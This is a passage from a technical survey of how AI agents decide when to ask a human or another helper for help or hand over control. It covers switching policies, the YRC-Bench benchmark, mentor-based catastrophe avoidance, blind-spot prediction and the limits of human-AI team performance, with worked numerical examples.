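In ordinary prediction, this problem is called *learning to defer*, and a model either answers or passes the question to an expert. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Query Is Not a Commitment* that an inaccurate expert can still be worth asking if its errors are predictable. Suppose a weather model's forecasts are always 3 degrees too high, plus some random error with variance 1. Its average squared error is 9 + 1 = 10, and the fee for a forecast is 2. A system whose own average squared error is 6 would not buy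 the forecast to use as is, because the total would be 10 + 2 = 12. If the system subtracts the 3 degrees, the total falls to 1 + 2 = 3, and the forecast is worth buying.

The system has to learn the correction from forecasts it has paid for. Early on, the correction is poor, so the expert doesn't seem worth the fee. If the system then stops querying that expert, it gets no more data on them and can't learn that their corrected forecasts would have been worth the fee. Montreuil and colleagues' algorithm therefore favors a query whenever the expert's corrected error could still prove low. On four streams of test data, its total cost, including fees, was lower than that of seven methods that used the expert's answers unchanged.

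These results cover prediction and assume that requesting an answer does not change the outcome. This assumption fails when a helper takes control of a car, because the helper's actions affect what happens next.

### Why one step at a time is not enough

Suppose a delivery robot comes to a fork. The left branch crosses an icy bridge, the right branch is safe, and the robot's policy always goes left. The robot can't fail at the fork, so under the one-step rule it has no reason to ask for help there. On the bridge, the robot fails 30% of the time and the helper 10%, so the robot asks. The expected cost is then 15, with 10 from the helper's possible failure and 5 for asking. If the robot had asked at the fork, the helper would have gone right, and the total cost would have been 5. The Catcher agent that asked for help while still far from the bad fruit benefited in the same way.

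The loss L can also change during a run. Suppose a run lasts 1,000 steps, each completed step is worth 1, a failure ends the run, and the helper never fails. If asking for help carries a penalty of 5, it is worthwhile at step 10 when the risk of failure is above about 0.5%, because a failure there loses 990. At step 990 a failure loses only 10, so the threshold rises to 50%.

Switching also carries a penalty, because a person who takes over must first work out what is going on. Suppose this penalty is 3 for each switch, in either direction, on top of the penalty of 5 for every step under the helper's control. If the agent's risk alternates between 6% and 8%, an agent with a single threshold of 7% would switch at every step. Each switch would add a penalty of 3 to reduce the expected penalty by 1.

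A better rule has two thresholds. If the risk is expected to stay at p for n steps, a handover and the later return cost 6 together, so handing over pays if

n × [100 × (p − 0.02) − 5] > 6

The same calculation, with the signs reversed, applies to an agent that takes control back for n steps before it needs help again.

| Length of the period | Hand over above | Take back below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 13% | 1% |
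| 3 steps | 9% | 5% |
| 10 steps | 7.6% | 6.4% |

Between the two thresholds, whoever has control should keep it.

### Switching as a Markov decision process

Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, put all these costs into one problem. At each step, a switching policy chooses who acts, based on the current state and on who was in control a moment ago. Its aim is to minimize the expected value of

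total cost = Σ (road cost + control cost + switching cost)

The sum runs over all steps. The road cost, c′(s, a), depends on what happens on the road when the driver takes action a in state s. The control cost, c_c(d), is the charge for having driver d in control, and the switching cost, c_x(d′, d), is the charge for changing from driver d to driver d′. The lowest expected cost from step t onward, in state s with d as the previous driver, is

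v_t(s, d) = min over d′ of { c_c(d′) + c_x(d′, d) + Σ_a p_{d′}(a | s) × [ c′(s, a) + E v_{t+1}(s′, d′) ] }

where p_{d′}(a | s) is the probability that driver d′ takes action a. A computer can solve this backward from the last step. The term v_{t+1} accounts for the effect of today's handover on tomorrow's states, which the one-step rule leaves out. Because the previous driver is part of the input, the solution can also hand over at one level of risk and take back at another.

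Usually nobody knows exactly how the drivers behave or how the road responds. The algorithm estimates both from experience, with a margin of error around each estimate, and plans as if the most favorable case within those margins were true. This makes it try arrangements on which it has little data. It keeps the estimates for the drivers separate from those for the road because a left turn has the same effect whoever makes it, so every driver's actions help improve a single model of the road.

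Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues prove that the algorithm's regret, or how much worse it performs in total than the best switching policy, grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. With 100 times as many steps, regret rises about tenfold, so regret per step falls to about a tenth. For a single team of drivers, the bound is no better than that of UCRL2, a general-purpose algorithm. The new bound is better for several teams on similar roads, because they can share a model of the road. Going from one team to ten multiplies the largest part of the new bound by about 3.2 and the UCRL2 bound by ten.

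The experiments used a simulated three-lane road, with penalties of 10 for hitting a car, 4 for a stone and 2 for grass. The machine driver had learned by reinforcement learning in episodes that started without traffic. The human drivers, also simulated, chose the lane they judged to have the lowest penalty, but their judgments contained random errors. The machine therefore drove better than the humans on empty roads but worse in traffic.

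In later episodes, the switching policy used the machine when there was little or no traffic and switched to the human as traffic got heavier. With no penalty for human control or switching, it used the human more often in heavy traffic. Over 20,000 episodes with one team, the algorithm and UCRL2 performed about equally well. With ten teams and 5,000 episodes, the algorithm had clearly lower regret than UCRL2, as expected from the theory.

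Two features of this setting made the problem easier than finding a blind spot. The traffic level was part of the state, so the switching policy could use the feature that separated good situations from bad ones. The algorithm also learned that the machine drove badly in traffic by letting it drive there, which is acceptable only in a simulator. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues assume that people drive the same way however often control switches between them and the machine, but note that this is often untrue.

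### Training the agent for a shared task

The machine's policy in those experiments was fixed, and it had learned to drive alone. Straitouri, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage*, trained the machine and the switching rule together. They call the rule a triage policy. In each state it compares

Q(s, machine) = c_c(machine) + Σ_a π_M(a | s) × q(s, a)

Q(s, human) = c_c(human) + Σ_a π_H(a | s) × q(s, a)

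and gives control to the one with the lower expected cost, apart from occasional random choices during training. π_M and π_H are the machine's and the human's policies, and q(s, a) is the expected cost of action a and everything after it, including later handovers. The comparison takes place at every step, so the method needs no separate rule for taking control back. The costs include a charge for each step of control but none for the switch itself.

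Training has two stages. The first uses only recordings of a person driving alone, so the machine cannot cause an accident. The method reweights these recordings to estimate what would happen with the machine in control. For example, if the machine would turn left 60% of the time in a state where the person did so 20% of the time, each recorded left turn counts three times. This fails if the person never turned left there, because there are no left turns to reweight. Straitouri and colleagues assume that the recordings cover every action the machine might need.

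The second stage, in which the person and the machine drive together, is necessary because frequent switching adds to the person's mental load and may make them drive worse. Recordings of people driving alone can't show this effect. In simulated driving, the combined method did better than several alternatives, including an extension of the earlier switching algorithm.

Joint training may have a drawback for safety. The machine's behavior in states where the person nearly always has control hardly affects the training objective, so training does little to improve it. If the person fails to respond in such a state, the machine may do worse than one trained to drive alone.

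### An agent that has never met its helper

Both switching methods need data on the helper, and they learn at least partly while the helper and the agent take turns. But developers often have access to neither the helper nor the real environment during training. *YRC-Bench* (short for "yield and request control"), the 2025 benchmark mentioned earlier, studies this harder case. An agent learns a task in a training environment and then works in a changed version of it, such as a larger maze, a harder game level or a table with blocks of different colors. A helper is available there, but the agent has never worked with it.

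At each step, a coordination policy decides whether the agent or the helper acts. The score is the task reward minus a fixed price for each step on which the helper acts:

score = Σ [ r_t − price × (1 if the helper acts at step t, otherwise 0) ]

The benchmark has 19 environments: three grid mazes, eleven video games and five tasks in which a simulated robot arm follows written instructions. In the mazes and games, the helper is a second agent trained by reinforcement learning on the changed version. For the robot arm, it is a program with hand-written rules.

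Even a simple coordination policy needs tuning, for example to set the confidence level below which the agent should ask for help, but developers have nothing to tune it on without the helper or the test environment. The benchmark therefore simulates a similar situation in the training environment. A weakened agent acts as the learner, and the original agent, which is competent there, acts as the helper. The weakened agent should do about as badly in training as the original does in the test environment. For confidence measures, the researchers ran the weakened agent 64 times, took eleven candidate thresholds from the distribution of its confidence scores, and kept the one that earned the most reward.

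They compared 23 methods, counting variants:

| Method | Variants | When the helper acts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 3 | Always, never, or on a coin flip |
| Random asking | 1 | At random, at a tuned rate |
| Confidence measures | 5 | When the agent's confidence is below a tuned threshold |
| Deep SVDD, a novelty detector | 7 | When the input is far from the training data |
| Controllers trained with the helper in the test environment | 7 | When a neural network decides |

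The controllers in the last row have access that the problem rules out, so they serve as an estimate of what is achievable.

In the preprint's results, no method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Three wins are weak evidence that a method is better than the others, because if 20 equally good methods won environments at random, we would expect at least one to win three or more. Methods tuned with the weakened agent came first in 14 environments, and the fixed rules, which need no tuning, came first in the other five. The journal version, also from 2025, describes the same problem, validation strategy and diagnosis.

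Asking for help at random beat more sophisticated methods in several environments, as it had in the CoinRun experiment by Trinh and colleagues. One likely reason is that an agent can be confident while it is stuck. If it keeps walking into a wall with high confidence, a confidence threshold will never trigger a request for help. An agent with a 10% chance of asking at each step has an 88% chance of getting help within 20 steps. Random asking also spreads requests over the whole run, so some come early enough to matter.

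To find out what limited the methods, the researchers replaced one part of each at a time. When they chose among the candidate rules using the true test results instead of the weakened agent, performance improved little in most environments except the games CoinRun and BossFight. When they replaced the candidate rules with neural-network controllers trained in the test environment, performance improved substantially in 10 of the 19 environments.

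They conclude that the usual methods search too narrow a range of policies. A confidence threshold, such as "ask when confidence is below 0.6", cannot express "ask near ledges, unless the coin is already behind you". This explanation is plausible, but the replacement controllers differed in two ways, since they could represent more complex rules and had also practiced with the helper in the test environment. A flexible controller without that practice might do no better than a threshold, because it would have had no way to learn about the ledges.

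In 15 of the 19 environments, controllers that received the raw observation did better than those that received only the agent's internal activations or action probabilities. The result was similar in the earlier CoinRun experiment. Confidence measures significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments.

The benchmark left out environments where the researchers could not build a weakened agent that matched the original's test performance. Matching also requires a rough idea of how badly the original will do after the change, which developers may not have. The tuning method may therefore not work as well in other settings. A developer using any of these methods should at least compare it with asking for help at random at the same rate. A short trial with the real helper may be more useful than a better confidence measure.

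### Risks that multiply

An average score treats a fatal error as a loss that good performance elsewhere can make up for. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study errors that nothing can make up for. If the agent survives step t with probability μ_t, given that it has survived so far, its chance of surviving all T steps is

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

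A policy with a 0.1% risk of failure per step has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of completing 1,000 steps without failing. To raise that chance to 99%, the risk per step must fall to about 1 in 100,000.

At each step the agent receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows the action the mentor would take. The agent never observes the survival probabilities. This is realistic, since a driver who gets home safely doesn't learn how close the trip came to an accident. Regret is the mentor's chance of surviving the whole run minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues look for an agent whose total regret and share of steps spent asking both approach zero as runs get longer. Most learning theorists require only that the average regret per step approach zero, which would permit a fatal crash in a long enough run.

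An agent that asks only sometimes must transfer what it learned in one situation to others. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. If π^m is the mentor's policy, then for any two inputs x and x′,

| μ(x, π^m(x)) − μ(x, π^m(x′)) | ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

Here L is a constant, not the loss from the cost rule. If the agent in situation x copies what the mentor did in a similar situation x′, its survival probability differs from that of the right action by at most L times the distance between x and x′. With L = 0.1 and a distance of 0.02, copying adds at most 0.2 percentage points of risk.

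### Why asking occasionally can't guarantee safety in general

Local generalization alone is not enough to prevent catastrophe when the agent rarely queries the mentor. Plaut and colleagues prove that any algorithm whose share of queries approaches zero has worst-case regret approaching 1. In the worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe. This holds even if the algorithm knows L and all the inputs in advance.

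The proof divides the range of inputs into many equal sections. In each section, a coin flip decides which of two actions is safe, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. The wrong action is most dangerous in the middle of a section and harmless at its edges, which keeps the example consistent with local generalization. The agent can only guess in any section where it has never asked.

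Suppose L is 1, the run has a million steps and 10,000 sections, and the agent may make 1,000 queries. The agent makes no query in at least 9,000 sections, so it makes about 450,000 wrong choices. Each wrong choice carries an average risk of 0.0025%, so the agent's chance of surviving the run is roughly 1 in 77,000.

The number of sections must be between the number of queries and the number of steps. With only 500 sections, the agent could ask once in each and make no mistakes. With a million, each would be so narrow that a wrong action would do almost no harm, and the agent would have about an 88% chance of surviving.

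### When asking does work

In the impossibility proof, the mentor follows a rule that gets more complicated the longer the run lasts. The outcome changes if the agent knows a limited class of policies that includes the mentor's. One measure of a class is its VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class has a policy for every way of assigning one of two actions to each situation. For example, the class of rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than a certain distance" has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule brakes at 20 meters but not at 10. In the proof, the dimension equals the number of sections.

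A low VC dimension is enough if the inputs are reasonably spread out. If they are not, an adversary in standard online learning could cause endless mistakes, even with the braking rules, by repeatedly choosing a distance in the middle of the range about which the agent is still unsure. For completely adversarial inputs, the theorem therefore assumes a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure that limits how many mistakes such an adversary can force. This assumption is not always necessary, since Plaut and colleagues show that the problem can be solved for at least some classes with a finite VC dimension and an infinite Littlestone dimension.

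Under either of the theorem's two conditions, this algorithm achieves both goals:

1. The agent gives every candidate policy a weight, draws one at random in proportion to the weights, and considers the action it proposes.
2. At random moments, the agent asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. At every step, the agent also measures the distance to the nearest earlier query in which the mentor chose the proposed action. If the distance is above a threshold, it asks and follows the mentor.
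4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how dangerous each one is. For example, if the agent makes 200 mistakes, L is 0.1 and the distance threshold is 0.0005, each mistake adds at most 0.00005 to the risk, and all 200 together add at most 0.01, or 1%.

Unlike an ordinary novelty detector, the distance check depends on the action the agent is about to take. Suppose the agent has asked the mentor for help at many pedestrian crossings, and the mentor always braked. A novelty detector would class the next crossing as familiar. But if the agent is about to accelerate, there is no nearby example of the mentor doing so, and the agent asks for help.

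The guarantee compares the agent's performance with the mentor's. If the mentor has a blind spot, the agent will copy it, and the regret will still be close to zero.

### Irreversible actions and long-term reward

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may never get anything done. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to Markov decision processes in which the agent also has to earn reward, some actions have permanent effects and nobody resets the environment. In their example, an agent faces two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help, it can only find out which is which by taking one.

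Their definition of regret compares two separate runs from the same starting point, one by the mentor and one by the agent, so a crash counts against the agent at every later step. If the comparison covered only the states that the agent reached, an agent that had wrecked its car would count as performing perfectly from then on, because no driver could do better with that car.

The proof works in three stages:

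1. It starts with a standard learning algorithm that is told the right action after every step, and shows how to run it with feedback on only k random steps out of T. The bound on the number of mistakes rises by a factor of T/k.
2. Adding the distance check turns this into an algorithm that avoids catastrophe.
3. Any algorithm that avoids catastrophe in every environment covered by the assumptions also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

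The last stage of the proof splits the regret into two parts. The first arises because the agent reaches worse states than the mentor would have, and the second because it acts worse than the mentor would in the states it reaches. For the first part, the proof treats any departure from where the mentor's action would have led as a kind of catastrophe. An agent that keeps the total probability of these departures low stays close to the mentor's path. This requires local generalization for transitions too, so that taking the action the mentor took in a similar state leads to similar states.

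The agent's average reward per step therefore approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps with a query approaches zero. Both can take an extremely long time. The query bound in the 2024 paper grows with T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), and the one in the 2025 paper with T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The table shows what these terms imply for a run of a million steps, leaving out the constants and other factors in the bounds.

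| Dimensions | Share of steps with a query, 2024 bound | Share of steps with a query, 2025 bound | Increase in run length that halves the 2025 share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 16 times |
| 3 | 37% | 18% | 256 times |
| 10 | 72% | 53% | 4.2 million times |

The number of queries rises so quickly because the agent needs examples from the whole space of situations, and a space with more dimensions requires far more examples. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, although a good description of the scene may need far fewer. Plaut and colleagues write that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and they suggest that data collected beforehand could replace many of the queries. Neither result comes with an experiment, so the theory shows that safe learning with a mentor is possible under these assumptions, but not that any current agent can do it.

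### Situations that look identical

Local generalization fails if two situations look the same to the agent but require different actions. Suppose the agent has asked about a white van and the mentor drove on. An ambulance then produces the same observation. The distance between the two observations is zero, so for any value of L, the assumption implies that driving on is as safe as pulling over, which is false. The distance check also fails, because the agent finds its earlier query at distance zero and does not ask again.

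The theorems do not cover this case. They assume that the agent observes everything relevant, and the 2025 paper lists this among its limitations.

If the observations differ slightly, the guarantee holds formally but may be worthless. Suppose the observation of the ambulance is at a distance of 0.001 from that of the van, and driving on lowers the survival probability by 0.5. L must then be at least 500. Because the bounds on regret are proportional to L, the agent would need a very small distance threshold, and therefore a huge number of queries, to stay safe.

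Plaut and colleagues reply to a similar objection with an example from medicine. A 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot normally carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, a good description of the image would place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need that description itself, as long as it can measure how far a new situation is from earlier ones.

For a blind spot, this still requires a distance measure that registers the relevant difference. As with runtime monitors, a measure based on the raw image might detect a difference that the agent has learned to ignore, but not one that the sensors never recorded. It would also have to treat a small emblem on the door as important, and nothing in the training data indicates that the emblem matters.

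The mentor's answers can reveal the problem if the agent asks at the right moment. If a consistent mentor gives two different answers to the same observation, that observation covers more than one situation. But if the agent meets 2,000 large white vehicles, ten of them ambulances, and asks at random 1% of the time, the chance that it asks about at least one ambulance is only about 10%.

Even an agent that knows about the ambulances may be right not to ask. It can only apply the cost rule to the average over all large white vehicles, where its risk of failure is 0.5%. That is far below the 7% threshold from the start of this section, so it should drive on, even though it will fail every time the vehicle is an ambulance. A microphone could make asking worthwhile whenever it raised an alarm, because at the high alarm threshold in the earlier siren example, 9% of alarms came from ambulances,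 which is above 7%.

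## Modelling the weaknesses of both the agent and the human

The rule for handovers compares the agent's risk with the helper's. The map of blind spots learned from human feedback covered only the agent's risk, because it was built on the assumption that the helper was always right. Ramakrishnan and colleagues dropped this assumption in 2019. Their method predicts where the agent and the human will each fail, before either has acted in the full real environment. At each step, the one with the lower predicted risk takes control. They call this joint execution.

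### Three worlds and two partial views

The agent learns in a simulator that lacks some parts of reality. The human gives a limited number of demonstrations, and only in a part of the real world where they feel comfortable. In the paper's example, a real highway has both trucks and ambulances, but the simulated roads have cars and trucks and no ambulances. The human knows how to react to an ambulance but dislikes driving near large trucks, so they demonstrate only on roads without them.

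The agent and the human therefore each rely on only some of the features that matter. F_a is the set of features the agent's policy uses, and F_h is the set that explains the human's actions. The method assumes the two sets together contain every feature needed for safe driving, and that the agent can perceive even the features it ignores. The demonstrations come without rewards, so the method has to infer errors by comparing the human's actions with the agent's.

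### Finding the features that the agent ignores

The search for missing features starts with behavior cloning, which trains a model to predict what a demonstrator will do in each situation. Ramakrishnan and colleagues used logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight, and kept every feature with a nonzero weight. This removes features such as tree color, which doesn't help predict how the human drives.

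Some of the remaining features may add nothing to what the agent already uses. For example, a camera feature that detects cars may predict when the human brakes, but the agent may already get the same information from a proximity sensor. A greedy elimination procedure removes such duplicates:

1. Train a model to predict the demonstrations from the agent's features and the human's features together, and measure its accuracy.
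2. Leave out each of the added human features in turn, retrain the model and measure the accuracy again.
3. If the best of these smaller models is at least as accurate as the original, discard the feature it left out and repeat step 2.
4. Stop when every further removal would lower the accuracy.

Suppose the full model predicts 90% of the human's actions. Without the camera's car detector it still predicts 90%, but without the ambulance detector it predicts only 84%, so the procedure discards the car detector and keeps the ambulance detector as a missing feature.

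Greedy elimination can wrongly discard features that matter only as a group. Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge this, but in their experiments the procedure kept enough features to perform well.

### Labeling two sets of blind spots

The method next labels situations from the simulator and the demonstrations as safe or as blind spots, separately for the agent and the human.

| Source of the situation | Agent has a blind spot if | Human has a blind spot if |
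|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Never | The human's predicted action is much worse than the agent's |
| Demonstrations | Their actions differ and a missing feature is active | Their actions differ and no missing feature is active |

In the simulator, the method treats the agent's policy as optimal and uses its Q-values to judge the human. The cloned model predicts what the human would do in state s, and the human gets a blind spot label if

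Q(s, agent's action) − Q(s, human's predicted action) > ε

If the agent's action near a truck has a value of −1 and the human's predicted action has a value of −40, the difference is 39, which exceeds any reasonable margin ε.

The agent learned its Q-values in a world without ambulances, so they are unreliable in the demonstrations. The method therefore checks where the human's action differs from the agent's and looks for a likely cause. If the human pulls over where the agent would drive on, and the ambulance detector is active, the agent has probably overlooked something. If none of the features the agent lacks is active, the agent presumably has all the information it needs, so the method attributes the mismatch to a random error by the human.

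Labelling random errors matters even though they are not blind spots. Suppose the human makes a mistake in 20% of ordinary situations and the agent makes none. Without these labels, the two would seem equally safe in those situations, and the human might get control half the time.

### Estimating how common each blind spot is

Simulated data is much more plentiful than demonstrations, so the raw label counts are misleading. Suppose there are 10,000 simulated states, 25% of them human blind spots, and 500 demonstration states, 40% of them agent blind spots. In the combined data, 24% of the states are human blind spots and only 2% are agent blind spots. A classifier trained on this data would predict that the agent hardly ever fails.

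To correct this, the method estimates the shares of real situations that are agent blind spots (α_a), human blind spots (α_h) and safe for both (α_n). It assumes that the simulation contains only safe states and human blind spots, in the same ratio as reality, and that the demonstrations contain only safe states and agent blind spots, again in the real ratio. In the example, this gives

α_h / (α_h + α_n) = 0.25

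α_a / (α_a + α_n) = 0.40

α_a + α_h + α_n = 1

The first equation gives α_h as one third of α_n, and the second gives α_a as two thirds of α_n. The three shares sum to 1, so α_n is one half, α_a is one third and α_h is one sixth. The method then resamples the labeled data to match these shares, which raises agent blind spots from 2% of the training data to 33%.

An unrepresentative set of demonstrations would distort the result. If the human drove mostly near a hospital, ambulances might appear in 40% of the demonstration states but in only 10% of states on comparable ordinary roads. Using 10% in the second equation would make the share of agent blind spots 8% instead of 33%.

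Finally, the method trains two random forests on the selected features. One predicts the probability p_a that a state is a blind spot for the agent, and the other predicts the same probability for the human, p_h. The agent acts if p_a ≤ p_h, and otherwise the human does. This matches the earlier cost rule with the cost of asking for help set to zero. The human takes over when p_a is 5% and p_h is 4%, and also when they are 90% and 85%, even though both will probably fail in the second case. The rule has no penalty for switching back and forth. Ramakrishnan and colleagues chose it as a simple way to test the predictions, and suggest that other rules could limit the number of handovers.

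### Tests in a game and on a simulated highway

The "human" in the experiments was a second policy trained by reinforcement learning in the demonstration world. In the new version of Catcher, the fruit varied in color and size. All the fruit in the agent's simulator was the same size, so the agent learned to ignore size. The human saw only blue fruit and learned to ignore color.

| Fruit | In the agent's simulator | In the demonstrations | Blind spot |
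|---|---|---|---|
| Small blue | Yes | Yes | None |
| Small red | Yes | No | Human |
| Large blue | No | Yes | Agent |

The other task was driving on a three-lane highway. The agent had blind spots near ambulances, and the human had them near trucks. The state description had 106 features, including the positions of the nearest car, truck and ambulance in each lane.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared joint execution against control by the agent alone, control by the human alone and an "optimal" handover policy. They obtained the handover policy by training another learner in the real environment to choose between the agent and the human at each step. Unlike joint execution, this learner could learn from real rewards.

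In both tasks, joint execution earned nearly as much reward as the optimal handover and much more than the agent or the human alone. This held as the share of agent blind spots rose and the share of human ones fell. On the highway, every approach earned less as ambulances became more common, because sometimes neither driver had a safe action.

Another test showed why the search for missing features is necessary. The trees were green in the simulator and red in every real scene. Without this feature selection, the classifier associated red trees with the agent's blind spots, so the human always got control and the team did only as well as the human alone. Distracting textures had the same effect in Catcher. With feature selection and enough demonstrations, joint execution matched the optimal handover in both tasks.

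In a further highway test, the human made random errors in otherwise safe situations. All the approaches did worse as these errors became more frequent, but joint execution now did better than the "optimal" handover. The handover policy had been trained with a human who made no random errors, so it kept giving the human control where the agent would have been safer. Joint execution had recorded the unexplained mismatches as human errors and favoured the agent in those situations. An optimal handover retrained with the error-prone human should do at least as well as joint execution, so the result shows only that a handover policy needs to account for the helper's random errors.

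### Where the assumptions may fail

A real person may not fail where the method predicts. The demonstrations contain no trucks, so the cloned model gives the truck features no weight and predicts that the human will drive as if trucks did not exist. This prediction was correct for the simulated human, who had never encountered a truck. A real driver who avoids trucks out of nervousness would probably still brake for them. The method could therefore label a situation as a person's blind spot when it only lacks data on how that person acts there.

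The method also gives random errors and blind spots the same label. The Generative Error Model, which Ramakrishnan and colleagues introduced in 2021, separates them. In the kitchen experiment, as on the grid, it did better than a version that assumed a 1% error rate. It did nearly as well as a version with the rate fixed at 20%, which was close to the true rate. However, it required information about which actions were errors, which is not available during joint execution.

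Action mismatches are an imperfect substitute. If the agent and the human make the same mistake, there is no mismatch and the situation counts as safe for both. A harmless human habit, such as changing lanes before every bridge, can cause the opposite problem. The bridge then helps to predict the human's actions, so the method may treat it as a missing feature and label every bridge as a blind spot of the agent.

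Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that mismatches will tend to overestimate the agent's blind spots, which makes the handover policy cautious. But an unnecessary handover wastes the helper's time and, if the helper is fallible, can also cause an accident.

Later researchers trained systems on outcomes instead of mismatches. Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2023), in *Compensating for Sensing Failures via Delegation in Human-AI Hybrid Systems*, used reinforcement learning to train a manager to choose between a simulated human driver and an autonomous one. Conditions such as fog or darkness could impair the perception of one driver, both or neither. The manager received penalties for collisions and frequent switching, and it avoided collisions whenever at least one driver could. It earned up to 390% more reward than a manager that chose at random, although random choice is a weak baseline. *Optimizing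 Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (2024) describes a similar manager whose team performed up to about 1.87 times as well as the better driver alone.

Like the switching algorithms described earlier, these managers need a simulator that contains the relevant dangers. Joint execution was meant for cases where the simulator lacks them.

The 2019 method also depends on features defined by hand, such as "ambulance two positions ahead". A policy that works from camera images has no such list. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest building a library of features from deep learning models, such as detectors for different vehicles. The features need not be perfect, since a detector that recognizes 30% of ambulances would still allow a handover in those cases. The named features that Ahmed and colleagues extracted from a robot policy's activations might serve as such a library, but nobody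 appears to have tried this.

### When a team can beat both of its members

A team has complementary performance if it does better than each of its members alone. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which only about 30% of human-AI combinations achieved this.

Handing over control cannot help if both members would fail. The overlap between their failures therefore limits what any handover policy can achieve. If the members have error rates e₁ and e₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

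P(both fail) = e₁e₂ + ρ √(e₁(1 − e₁) e₂(1 − e₂))

The table applies this formula to two members who each succeed 80% of the time.

| Error correlation | Both fail | Exactly one fails | Success rate if the right one always acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 32% | 96% |
| 0.4 | 10.4% | 19.2% | 89.6% |
| 0.8 | 16.8% | 6.4% | 83.2% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 80% |

The prior equations for joint execution assume that the agent and the human share no blind spots. In the worked example, the agent fails in one third of situations and the human in a different sixth, so the correlation between their failures is about −0.32. With a correlation of zero, both would fail in about 6% of situations. The experiments thus tested the method with unusually complementary partners.

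The partners also need different strengths. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, divide cases into types and assume that the team's loss on each type lies between the losses of its two members. They prove that the team can't beat both members if one is at least as good as the other on every type.

When the algorithm is better on average, the team beats both members if and only if

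(H − A) × E[w] < Cov(w, δ_a − δ_h)

H and A are the average losses of the human and the algorithm, and w is the weight the team gives the human on each type of case. δ_a and δ_h are how far the algorithm's and the human's losses on that type are above their averages. In a handover, w is 1 when the human acts and 0 otherwise. The condition then means that the human's average loss on the cases they handle must be lower than the algorithm's would have been.

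Donahue and colleagues illustrate this with two equally common types of case. The human and the algorithm both find type 1 harder, but the algorithm is better than the human at type 1 and worse at type 2.

| Type of case | Human's loss | Algorithm's loss | Weight on the human | Team's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

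The team beats both members even though it gives each some weight on cases the other handles better. A perfect handover would reduce the loss to about 0.28. In another example, the team relies mostly on the weaker member for each type of case, and its loss is 0.79, worse than the human's 0.75 and the algorithm's 0.50.

These calculations treat each case separately, so they leave out the effect of a handover on later situations.

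### Why the more confident member may be the wrong choice

It seems natural to give control to whoever predicts the lower risk of failure. But this can make the team worse than both of its members, even if each one's predictions are calibrated, meaning that a predicted risk of 20% corresponds to failure in 20% of such cases. In this invented example, four situations are equally common:

| Situation | Agent's predicted risk | Agent's actual risk | Human's predicted risk | Human's actual risk | Risk if the lower prediction decides |
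|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| B | 30% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| C | 20% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| D | 30% | 50% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Average | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 32.5% |

The agent predicts a 20% risk of failure in situations A and C, and it does fail in 20% of them on average. But in A, where the human predicts a higher risk, the agent's actual risk is 40%, so its prediction is wrong in exactly the cases where the comparison matters.

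Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, study fixed rules that combine the calibrated probabilities of a team's members into a yes-or-no prediction. They prove that if such a rule never does worse than the least accurate member, it must in effect always follow the same member. The only exception is when another member is completely certain, because calibration then guarantees that this member is right. One safe arrangement is therefore to put one member in charge and let the other correct only obvious errors.

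The theorem does not rule out better teams in a particular setting. Peng and colleagues point out that a team can succeed if its members' errors are independent, or if it has data on how their predictions and the outcomes are related. In joint execution, both random forests use the same features. If their predictions were accurate for every combination of those features, choosing the lower risk would be the best available rule. But the method has no records of how the agent and the human performed in the same real situations, so it can't check this.

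Guo, Wu and Yiu studied how much a team can gain by using its members' answers and levels of confidence. Under their model, no rule based on this information can make the team outperform both members if the correlation between their errors is above a threshold. For two equally accurate members, the threshold is roughly equal to their accuracy, so members who are each right 55% of the time could benefit only if the correlation is below about 0.55.

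In a test of the theory on image labeling, human-model pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 percentage points over their better member on average. Pairs above it gained 0.3 points, which was compatible with no gain.

The simple formula for the threshold is exact only when accuracy is close to 50%, so it is a poor guide for policies that usually succeed. The result also assumes that the team sees only the answers and confidence levels. At 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.8, the team would gain nothing according to the simple formula, but a team that always recognized which member was right would gain 3.2 points. A handover policy could achieve some of that gain by using features of the situation itself.

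### Combining what both members know

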